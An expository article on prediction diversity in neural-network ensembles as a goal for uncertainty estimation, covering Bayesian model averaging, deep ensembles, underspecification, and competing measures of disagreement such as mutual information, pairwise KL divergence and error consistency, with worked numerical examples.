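# Diversity of predictions out of distribution as a goal for uncertainty estimation in neural networks

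## Why disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is wanted

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means estimating how much to trust each prediction. A common method is to train several neural networks, together called an ensemble, on the same data and compare their answers. If the members of the ensemble agree on a new input, a user has some reason to rely on their answer. If they disagree, the training data evidently allowed more than one answer, and the user should be careful.

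Comparing the predictions of ensemble members matters most on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, and it helps there only if the members do not all make the same mistake. Researchers have therefore come to treat prediction diversity (also called "spread" or "disagreement"), the amount by which the members' predictions differ on the same input, as a goal. They do not agree on whether ordinary training already produces enough of it, or on whether more of it makes uncertainty estimates better.

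### Where a network's fit ends

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A classifier is a network that turns an input, such as an image, into a probability for each class. Training begins with random weights. The training algorithm takes labelled examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the probability on the correct label shrinks), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the network puts high probability on the correct labels, and it usually does the same for new examples from the same source, called in-distribution inputs.

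The training loss counts errors only on training examples. If all the training videos showed daylight, the network's output for a street at night depends on which function happened to fit them. A classifier's probabilities must sum to one over the classes it has, and an image that belongs to none of them still gets a label. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for common skin conditions. It will label a photograph of a rare disease as normal skin, or as something like acne, because the disease is not among its classes.

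Such an output can also be confident, with nearly all the probability on one class. In the simplest classifier with two classes, a weighted sum of the input's features gives a score $s$, and the probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 10 gives 99.995%. The score's magnitude grows with distance from the boundary between the classes, so an input far out on one side, in a region with no training examples, gets a more confident prediction than one in the middle of the data. Deep networks have more complicated boundaries, but their probabilities likewise depend on which side of a boundary an input falls and how far from it, not on how many training examples are nearby.

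### Two kinds of doubt

A prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. For example, some people write a 1 that looks just like other people's 7, and no number of further examples will show which digit the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A classifier that has had no training examples of night-time streets has high epistemic uncertainty about them.

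*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by looking at the predictions of individual members. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every member spreads its probability evenly over the classes, and epistemic if every member makes a confident prediction but they predict different classes. The average prediction can be identical in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

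The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clean than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that it is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as either type depending on the model class and the features available. For example, cropping half of a digit out of every image turns a solvable problem into an ambiguous one. Estimation methods can also assign uncertainty to the wrong type. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), classifiers learned to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points from data with a square cut out of the middle. At least one method labelled the uncertainty inside the square as aleatoric, even though there was no training data there.

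### Averaging over models

The standard account of epistemic uncertainty is Bayesian. It starts from a prior $P(\theta)$, which gives a probability to every possible setting $\theta$ of the weights before any data arrive. Each training example then raises the probability of the settings that predicted it well:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probabilities of the possible models given the dataset $D$ of $N$ examples. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all models, each weighted by its posterior probability:

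$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a modern network, so the sum on the right estimates it using $M$ models drawn from the posterior or an approximation of the posterior.

A deep ensemble is a simple way to get such models. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016, published at NeurIPS 2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed training several networks, five by default, with the same architecture on the same full dataset and averaging their predicted probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order. The loss is a proper scoring rule, which is best on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so each network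 learns to express aleatoric uncertainty on its own. They presented the method as a non-Bayesian alternative, but Mucsányi and colleagues count it as Bayesian, with a very crude posterior that puts all its probability on $M$ points.

Averaging can make an ensemble's prediction less confident, and it can also make the ensemble pick a class that no member ranked first. In an example from the same textbook, one member gives three classes the probabilities 0.51, 0.01 and 0.48, and another gives them 0.01, 0.51 and 0.48. The average is 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, so the ensemble picks the third class.

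### The argument from what the data leave open

A network that is wrong near the training examples has a high loss, so training changes it. Training does not correct predictions this way farther from the examples, so many different networks can fit the examples equally well but may give different answers on a distant input. When they do, their disagreement shows that the training data are not enough to determine the answer. Detecting this disagreement does not require knowing the right answer.

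Suppose every training image shows either a red square, labelled A, or a blue circle, labelled B. A network can score perfectly by using colour, shape, or some mixture of the two. For a blue square, the colour rule predicts B and the shape rule predicts A, and both rules fit all the training data. If seven members of a ten-member ensemble used colour and three used shape, each with full confidence, the average would put 70% on B and 30% on A, which is far better than any single member's 100%. The exact figure deserves little weight, though, because it only reflects how many random seeds led to each rule, and nothing in the data favours colour over shape by seven to three. The members ought to agree on a slightly larger red square, even though it is also new, because both rules label it A.

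Mucsányi and colleagues call this kind of data diagonal, because in a grid of colours against shapes only the diagonal cells contain examples. They expect separately trained models to agree on the diagonal cells and generally disagree on the others.

Nothing forces the members of an ensemble to differ on unfamiliar inputs. Trained networks show a simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore the others. The textbook reports an experiment in which networks preferred colour to size, size to shape and shape to orientation, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. Ten networks trained on the red squares and blue circles could well all rely on colour. They would then all call the blue square a B, and the ensemble would be as overconfident as a single network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which applies ensembles to engineering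 simulations, notes that members that converge to highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that this happens in networks that process graphs.

The whole argument depends on the training pipeline being underspecified. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), use this term for a pipeline that can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these predictors as interchangeable, although they can behave very differently once deployed. In one of the paper's examples, an epidemic model fits the early case counts equally well with different parameters, but the predicted peaks differ by orders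 of magnitude.

Two versions of the textbook epidemic model can fit the same early data and still predict very different peaks. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate. In one version, each patient infects 0.2 people a day and stays ill for ten days on average, which is a recovery rate of 0.1 a day. In the other, each patient infects 1.1 people a day and stays ill for one day on average. Cases grow at the same rate of 0.1 a day in both, so the first weeks of data can't tell them apart. But the peak depends on the ratio of the two rates, so about 15% of the population is ill at once in the first version and 0.4% in the second.

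D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, was about 75.9%. On average, two of the networks gave different labels to about 16% of the ImageNet test images and to 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. Random seeds alone therefore produce disagreement, and more of it on shifted inputs, as the argument predicts. These results don't show whether 51% is as much disagreement as the evidence warrants.

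### Agreement where the evidence settles the answer

Ensemble members should agree on any input, familiar or not, for which the evidence determines the answer. On other inputs, they should make different predictions that are each plausible given the data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran them on images of letters. They measured the entropy of the average prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. Entropy on the letters rose as they added members to the ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network at prediction time, still gave some letters near-certain labels. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

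Spreading probability evenly over all classes can discard useful information about an unfamiliar input. To a digit classifier, the letter B could well be an 8, possibly a 3, but hardly a 2. An ensemble whose members split evenly between 8 and 3 keeps what the training data teach about shapes, while one that spreads its probability evenly over all ten digits discards it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted predictions on unknown classes to be closer to uniform, which is a reasonable first check on overconfidence. But if a test only checks whether uncertainty is higher on letters than on digits, the second ensemble scores better because its entropy on the B is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, against $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ for the first.

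OOD detection, which uses a score to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, is a common test. Mucsányi and colleagues accept it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty but point out that a model can be confident and right on an OOD input. For example, the blue square and the larger red square are both new, but only the blue square calls for doubt.

### What people do with the signal

The most direct use of disagreement is to decide when a system should defer to a person. Mucsányi and colleagues give a table of losses for a system that screens patients. Calling a diseased patient healthy has a loss of 10, calling a healthy patient diseased has a loss of 1, and saying "I don't know", which passes the case to a doctor, has a loss of 0.5 either way. If the probability of disease is $p$, the expected losses are $10p$, $1-p$ and $0.5$. The system should therefore answer "healthy" only when $p$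 is below 5%, answer "diseased" only when it is above 50%, and defer in between. Suppose that on an unusual scan, nine of ten ensemble members predict a 1% probability of disease and the tenth predicts 90%. Any of the nine alone would lead the system to answer "healthy", but the average is 9.9%, so the system passes the case to the doctor.

Disagreement between ensemble members can also guide active learning, which means choosing which examples to have people label. Total uncertainty is a poor guide because it keeps selecting inherently ambiguous inputs, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more labels will not help with those. Disagreement selects unfamiliar inputs on which the members' predictions differ, where a single label can rule out a whole family of models.

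Disagreement can also help catch errors in a learned reward. Developers of AI systems train a reward model on human preferences to score another model's outputs, then train the second model to score highly. This training tends to produce outputs unlike any that the human judges compared, and some of them score well only because the reward model is wrong. If several reward models give such an output very different scores, the developer can discount it, for instance by using only the lowest score. This works only if the reward models err in different directions.

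### From by-product to training target

Ensembles and the desire for members that differ both predate deep learning. As *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) recounts, Hansen and Salamon showed in 1990 that committees of networks outperform their individual members, and Leo Breiman's bagging made averaging a formal way to reduce variance. Breiman later proved a bound on the error of forests of decision trees that depends on how accurate the trees are and how strongly they are correlated. Good members are therefore individually accurate and make different mistakes, but these requirements can conflict. Bagging trains each member on a random resample of the data, which at the usual size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, since each example has a chance of roughly $1-1/e$ of being included. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging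 made their networks worse. They kept the full dataset and relied on random initialization for diversity.

In the 2017 method, diversity was a by-product. The paper's discussion suggested that explicitly de-correlating the networks' predictions "might promote ensemble diversity and improve performance even further". Several later methods, including Maximize Overall Diversity, put diversity into the training objective. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) addresses underspecified data in two stages. It uses unlabelled examples from the new domain to learn several different solutions, then uses a few labels from that domain to choose among them. On the coloured shapes, this would mean deliberately learning both a colour rule and a shape rule, then using a person's label for a blue square to choose between them.

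*probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, describes and benchmarks a different approach called Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles. Their loss pushes the weights to be as large as possible while the network still does well on the training data, so that performance holds up in distribution and collapses outside it. This makes unfamiliar inputs easy to detect. But it is closer to disagreement everywhere than to disagreement where the evidence no longer settles the answer. If an ensemble fully achieved it, nothing would stop its members from classifying the letter B as a 2.

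In a July 2026 survey of the field, Gillis and Trappenberg still rank the original method, plain deep ensembles, as the gold standard for high-quality uncertainty estimates.

### Doubt about the training procedure itself

The members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture, dataset, loss and optimiser, and differ only in their random seed. The spread of their predictions measures how reliably this procedure arrives at the same answer, but leaves out any doubt about whether the procedure was the right one. Ten networks that all classify by colour will agree on the blue square, yet the person who assembled the training set may have meant the labels to follow shape, and the networks' agreement is no evidence about which was meant. This omission is most serious where there is no ground truth to check against, as when developers train a model of human values. Much of the doubt there is about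 whether the data and the training method pick out the intended concept at all.

The familiar breakdown of prediction error gives the objection a more exact form. For a true function $f$, a trained model $\hat f$ that varies from one training run to the next, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the outcome, the expected squared error at an input is

$$\sigma^2 \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}\hat f - f\big)^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}\hat f\big)^2$$

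Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning*, argue that epistemic uncertainty consists of both the bias and the variance. The spread of an ensemble's predictions estimates the variance, but an error that every member shares is part of the bias, and comparing members cannot reveal it.

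Researchers interpret the spread of an ensemble's predictions differently. The paper on crash simulations holds that independently trained networks settle into different solutions, so their disagreement reflects real ambiguity in what the data can determine. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the same quantity more narrowly, as disagreement caused by random initialisation. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) warns that no term is epistemic merely because of its algebraic form, and cites earlier work that separates uncertainty due to limited or random data from uncertainty due to chance in the learning algorithm. When all members of an ensemble are trained on the same dataset, only the chance in the algorithm varies. Treating their disagreement as ambiguity in the data therefore assumes that random starts lead to a fair sample of the models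 the data allow, and simplicity bias is a reason to doubt this.

Ensemble members could differ in architecture, loss or choice of features as well as in seed. The spread of their predictions would then capture some of the uncertainty that varying the seed alone misses. But someone still has to choose which procedures to include, and that choice acts like a prior that isn't based on data.

Ensemble disagreement does not always match epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that in one idealised setting, disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In another setting, where the networks fit the training data exactly, the disagreement is noise from the random starting weights. Its size depends on a value the developer chooses, and it can be too large as easily as too small.

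## How prediction diversity is measured

The measured disagreement within an ensemble depends on the formula as well as on the networks. Two ensembles can disagree equally often but differ eighteenfold by another measure. A claim that networks disagree too little, or that more disagreement would help, therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

The measures below compare predictions rather than weights. D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel point out in *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) that networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so differences in weights can give a false sense of diversity. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs.

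### Measures of spread

For a given input, let $p_m(c)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to class $c$, and let $\bar p(c)$ be the average over all $M$ members. The simplest measure of spread is the variance of the predictions, summed over the classes:

$$V=\sum_{c}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(c)-\bar p(c)\big)^2$$

The most common measure is mutual information, which uses the entropy $H(p)=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

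$$I \;=\; H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)\;=\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The right-hand side uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting $q$ when the labels follow $p$. Mutual information is thus also the mean KL divergence of the members' predictions from their average. Some papers call this quantity the members' Jensen-Shannon divergence.

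To see where the name comes from, imagine picking a member at random and drawing a label from its prediction. Mutual information is the amount by which learning the member's identity would reduce uncertainty about the label. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this is a fundamentally Bayesian quantity, because it requires the model's parameters to be random. In an ensemble, the only randomness is the choice among $M$ networks, so mutual information cannot exceed $\ln M$, or about 1.61 for five members. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One bit is 0.693 nats.)

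A third measure compares the members with one another instead of with their average:

$$K=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

The table shows these measures for three ensembles of two members each, on a problem with two classes.

| Members' probabilities for class 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
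| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.368 |
| Average pairwise KL (nats) | 0 | 0.081 | 1.758 |
| Average member entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.325 |
| Top choices | tied | differ | differ |

For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, the average has an entropy of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ and each member has an entropy of 0.325. The difference is the mutual information, 0.368.

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes the pairwise KL divergence as a better measure of epistemic uncertainty. Comparing members with their average makes sense if the average approximates the truth well. The pairwise measure doesn't rely on this assumption. It allows that any member might be the true model and any other might be the one in use, and averages the divergence over these pairs. It is never smaller than mutual information. A follow-up, *On Information-Theoretic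 Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), also considers the divergence in the opposite direction, from the average to each member. Some papers include each member's comparison with itself in the pairwise average, which halves the value for two members. Under that convention, the pairwise measure equals the sum of the divergences in the two directions, here $0.368+0.511=0.879$.

The pairwise measure has no upper limit. If the two members' predictions change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001, the measure rises from 4.5 to 9.2, while mutual information only rises from 0.64 to 0.69. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single improbable class can therefore dominate the score. They describe a bounded alternative that averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence over pairs. Both pairwise measures require a lot of computation for large ensembles, since 100 members form 4,950 pairs.

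### Diversity plus the members' own doubt

Two of the measures separate disagreement between members exactly from the members' own uncertainty. Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives one decomposition, and Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use the other:

$$H(\bar p)=I+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)\qquad\qquad U(\bar p)=V+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)$$

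Here $U(p)=1-\sum_c p(c)^2$ is the chance that two labels drawn independently from $p$ differ. In each equation, the left side is total uncertainty, and the right side is diversity plus the average uncertainty of the members. The second equation gives $0.5=0.32+0.18$ for the members at 0.9 and 0.1, and $0.5=0.02+0.48$ for those at 0.6 and 0.4.

Regression, where networks predict a number, has a similar decomposition. Each member predicts a mean and a variance, and the total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the variance of the means roughly tracks mutual information when every member predicts a bell-shaped distribution of similar width. The two can diverge when the distributions have several peaks.

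The entropy decomposition also shows why mutual information must be small when each member is unsure. Total entropy is at most $\ln C$ with $C$ classes, so mutual information is at most $\ln C$ minus the average member entropy. If two members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each has an entropy of 0.673 nats. Since $\ln 2$ is 0.693, their mutual information can be at most 0.020 nats, and this pair reaches that maximum. A low value can therefore mean that the members agree, or that they favor different classes but only slightly.

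This matters when comparing ensembles trained in different ways. In the two-class classifier described earlier, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 2.20 and a probability of 0.6 to a score of 0.41, so dividing every score by 5.4 turns the strongly opposed pair into the mildly opposed one. Mutual information falls by 95%, although no member changes its top choice. Conversely, training that makes members more overconfident raises mutual information on inputs where they already disagreed.

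Variance and mutual information are closely related when disagreements are small. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) approximates mutual information by dividing each class's variance by twice its average probability and summing the results. In the two-class example with an average of 0.5, this sum equals the variance $V$. The approximation is less accurate for larger disagreements, so a $V$ of 0.02 closely matches the mutual information of 0.020, but a $V$ of 0.32 only roughly matches 0.368. Dividing by the average probability gives more weight to unlikely classes. For example, a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes 25 times as much when the average probability is 0.02 as when it is 0.5.

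### Counting disagreements

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two ensemble members have different top choices, averaged over all pairs of members. It is easy to understand and does not depend on how confident the members are. This is also a weakness, because with two classes, members that give the first class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 count as disagreeing just as much as members that give it 0.9 and 0.1.

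The disagreement rate also mixes diversity with error. If two members give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so two members that are each right on a share $a$ of the inputs can disagree on at most $2(1-a)$ of them. Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes and their errors are independent. They disagree on 9.5% of the inputs if each is 95% accurate, and on 42% if each is 70% accurate. The errors are independent in both cases, so the difference comes only from accuracy. A higher disagreement rate on shifted data may therefore reflect only lower accuracy.

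Error consistency corrects for this. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of inputs on which two members are both right or both wrong, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their accuracies. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

A value of 1 means that the members err on exactly the same inputs, and 0 means that their errors coincide as often as expected by chance. The value is 0 at both accuracies in the example above. The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two raters. People also apply Cohen's kappa to the predicted labels, with the chance level based on how often each member picks each class. That version still depends on accuracy. With two equally common classes, it is 0.81 for the 95% classifiers and 0.16 for the 70% classifiers.

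D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At their accuracy, two copies with unrelated errors would have disagreed on at least 37% of the test images. They actually disagreed on 16%, so their errors overlapped heavily. Some overlap is unavoidable, because some images are hard for any network. The copies disagreed more on ObjectNet, but that result is harder to interpret without a similar baseline for unrelated errors, because networks trained on ImageNet make far more errors there.

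Error consistency requires correct labels, and it is undefined on inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Two digit classifiers are both wrong about every letter, so their observed and expected agreement are both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Only measures that compare the predictions themselves work on such inputs.

### The dispute over mutual information

Researchers commonly treat mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and average member entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that both interpretations are unsound. They consider a learner with a probability distribution over the probability of class 1 and list properties that a measure of the learner's ignorance should have.

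Wimmer and colleagues' main objection to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty concerns complete ignorance. If a learner considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely for a binary outcome, its total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when a learner gives even odds to a probability of exactly 0 and a probability of exactly 1, even though that learner knows that the outcome is not random. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

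They also object that mutual information changes when all members' predicted probabilities shift by the same amount. Two members that predict 0.99 and 0.79 have the same variance as two that predict 0.6 and 0.4, but their mutual information is 0.062 instead of 0.020.

Mutual information cannot fall when the distribution spreads out around the same mean. The spread leaves the entropy of the average unchanged and, because entropy is a concave function, can only lower the average entropy of the hypotheses. The further criticism that mutual information can fail to rise in this case therefore does not hold. The paper's example moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test this property. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the criticism.

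Wimmer and colleagues also question adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get total uncertainty. A learner with no data should have the greatest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even when the outcomes are random. In three of four cases, their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew, although the randomness in the data had not changed. When they shrank images to as little as 3×3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed very low. The results were more encouraging on unfamiliar inputs, where a deep ensemble trained on rectangles became more uncertain about irregular polygons, although part of the increase appeared in the aleatoric term.

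As a partial remedy, several of the same researchers later proposed using the variance of each class's probability, which stays constant when all the hypotheses move together (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*). But variance also fails to reach its maximum at complete ignorance. Summed over both classes, it is 0.17 for the learner that considers every value equally likely and 0.5 for the learner that is split between 0 and 1. Sale and colleagues note that requiring a maximum at complete ignorance is itself controversial.

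Their paper also defends adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total. It defines total uncertainty as the loss that a learner expects from its best prediction, aleatoric uncertainty as the loss that would remain if it knew the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty as the difference. This difference is mutual information under log loss and variance under squared error. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) likewise derives the measure of uncertainty from the decision at hand, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* traces disagreements between measures to the curvature of the loss. On this view, the members at 0.99 and 0.79 do differ more than those at 0.6 and 0.4, at least under log loss, because they put the chance of class 2 at 1% and 21%, and a bet at long odds depends heavily on which is right.

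Mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, even though it can be derived from a loss. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the estimate can be far off even in very simple models with exact Bayesian updating, because a model with little data simulates future data poorly. Mutual information still chose better examples to label than total entropy did, even in setups where total entropy better estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. The paper explains that mutual information better tracks how much the next label would reveal about the parameters, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* goes further and proves that measuring epistemic uncertainty by mutual information is inconsistent with defining it as the part that more data can reduce.

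Variance and mutual information performed about equally well when Sale and colleagues tested OOD detection with ensembles of five networks. They report AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input scores as more uncertain than a random in-distribution input. For networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, AUROC was 89.5% with mutual information and 88.2% with variance. For networks trained on small photographs and tested on house numbers, it was 76.0% with mutual information and 76.1% with variance. The entropy decomposition remains standard practice, according to *probly* (November 2026).

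Mutual information measures conflict between ensemble members rather than ignorance. This is less of a problem for measuring prediction diversity, because diversity means conflict between members. The distinction matters when someone reads a low value as evidence of knowledge. Ten members that all predict 0.5 because none of them has learned anything have a mutual information of 0, and so do ten members that have correctly learned that both outcomes are equally likely.

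### Variance-gated scores

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, responded to these criticisms with measures that reduce the weight of a class when the members disagree about it. For each class, they compute a gate from the average probability $\bar p(c)$ and the standard deviation $s(c)$ across members:

$$\Gamma(c)=1-e^{-\bar p(c)/(k\,s(c))}$$

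The gate is close to 1 when the spread is small compared with the average, and falls towards 0 as the spread grows. The constant $k$ sets the gate's sensitivity. The method multiplies every member's probabilities by the gates, rescales them to sum to one, and applies the usual entropy decomposition.

A companion score uses only the two most probable classes. It divides the gap between their average probabilities by the sum of their standard deviations, which gives a ratio $r$, and then computes

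$$G=1-\bar p(1)\,\big(1-e^{-r}\big)$$

where $\bar p(1)$ is the average probability of the leading class. Two members that both predict 0.7 score 0.30. Members at 0.9 and 0.5 have the same average, but their disagreement raises the score to 0.56.

This score measures whether the leading class is safe to trust, not how diverse the predictions are. All three ensembles in the table have a gap of zero between their classes, so each gets the maximum score of 1, whether or not its members agree. The gated decomposition does not help with these ensembles either, because both classes have the same gate, which cancels in the rescaling and leaves mutual information unchanged.

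A fuller paper by the same researchers, *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026), compared the score with mutual information on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The two measures ranked the CIFAR-10 test images almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, but the correlations on CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.59 to 0.87. The researchers regard this difference as intended, because disagreement about the 40th most likely class should not affect whether to trust the most likely one. They claim that the score takes less computation, but not that it gives better estimates in general. Gillis and Trappenberg wrote in their July 2026 survey that nobody had yet benchmarked the approach against mutual information and the pairwise measures under distribution shift.

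### Predicting several inputs at once

All the measures so far look at one input at a time. A single label cannot reveal whether an average of 0.5 comes from members at 0.5 and 0.5 or at 0.9 and 0.1, because both ensembles give it the same probability. Several labels together can. An ensemble's joint prediction for inputs $x_1,\dots,x_\tau$ multiplies the probabilities within each member and only then averages over members:

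$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p_m(y_t\mid x_t)$$

Suppose two inputs are so alike that each member gives both the same probabilities. If one member gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the chance that both inputs belong to class 1 is $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$. Multiplying the averages gives only $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, because this treats the two labels as independent, when whichever member is right about one input is probably right about the other. The gap of 0.16 is the variance of the members' probabilities for class 1. Summed over both classes, it is 0.32, so the variance $V$ is exactly how much the chance that two such inputs share a label increases when it is calculated for each member and then averaged, instead of from the averaged probabilities.

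The gap grows quickly with more inputs. For ten similar inputs, the chance that all belong to class 1 is about 17% under the joint prediction and 0.1% under the multiplied averages. Someone who used the averages to decide about a whole batch, such as ten similar scans from a new machine, would badly underestimate the risk of being wrong about all of them.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) evaluates uncertainty estimates by the log loss of the joint prediction on the labels that occur, or equivalently by its KL divergence from the predictions of an ideal Bayesian learner with the same data. The two scores differ by a constant that does not depend on the model under test. Osband and colleagues later built the Neural Testbed, a set of artificial problems, to evaluate joint predictions.

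Unlike a measure of spread, this criterion can penalise too much diversity as well as too little. If the labels of the two similar inputs are independent coin tosses, the members at 0.9 and 0.1 have an expected joint loss of 1.65, which is worse than the 1.39 of members that both predict 0.5. If one of the opposed members gives the correct probability, and each is equally likely to be that member, the opposed pair does better, with a loss of 1.16 against 1.39. The criterion is useful only when the inputs are informative about each other. Two images drawn at random from a large collection usually have little in common, so the joint prediction is close to the product of the average predictions for each image.

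### Whether the spread is useful

A larger spread does not by itself make an ensemble better. Abe and colleagues use an identity that links variance to the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. On every input, whatever the correct label, the ensemble's Brier score is lower than the average member's by exactly $V$. In the two-class example, all three ensembles have a Brier score of 0.5. Their members average 0.5 when they agree, 0.52 when they predict 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.82 when they predict 0.9 and 0.1, so the extra diversity only offsets the members' larger errors. Wood and colleagues (2023) give an exact decomposition of log loss for ensembles that combine predictions by a geometric mean. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly note that diversity reduces this loss if everything else stays fixed, but that methods that increase diversity usually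 change the members' own errors too.

Researchers therefore test whether the uncertainty estimates are useful for a task. AUROC depends only on how the estimates rank the inputs, so multiplying every estimate by a thousand leaves it unchanged. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. Mutual information can have a sensible interpretation and still do poorly on this test, as later measurements on ImageNet show.

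A related measure, FPR@95, sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and reports the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. It describes performance at only one practical threshold, but it can reveal failures that don't show in the AUROC. Suppose a detector scores 90% of OOD inputs above every in-distribution input and the other 10% below all of them. Its AUROC is 90% and its FPR@95 is 10%. A second detector, whose scores for in-distribution and OOD inputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, can also have an AUROC of 90%, but its FPR@95 is 43%. Both measures penalize low uncertainty on any OOD input, even one that calls for no doubt, such as the larger red square.

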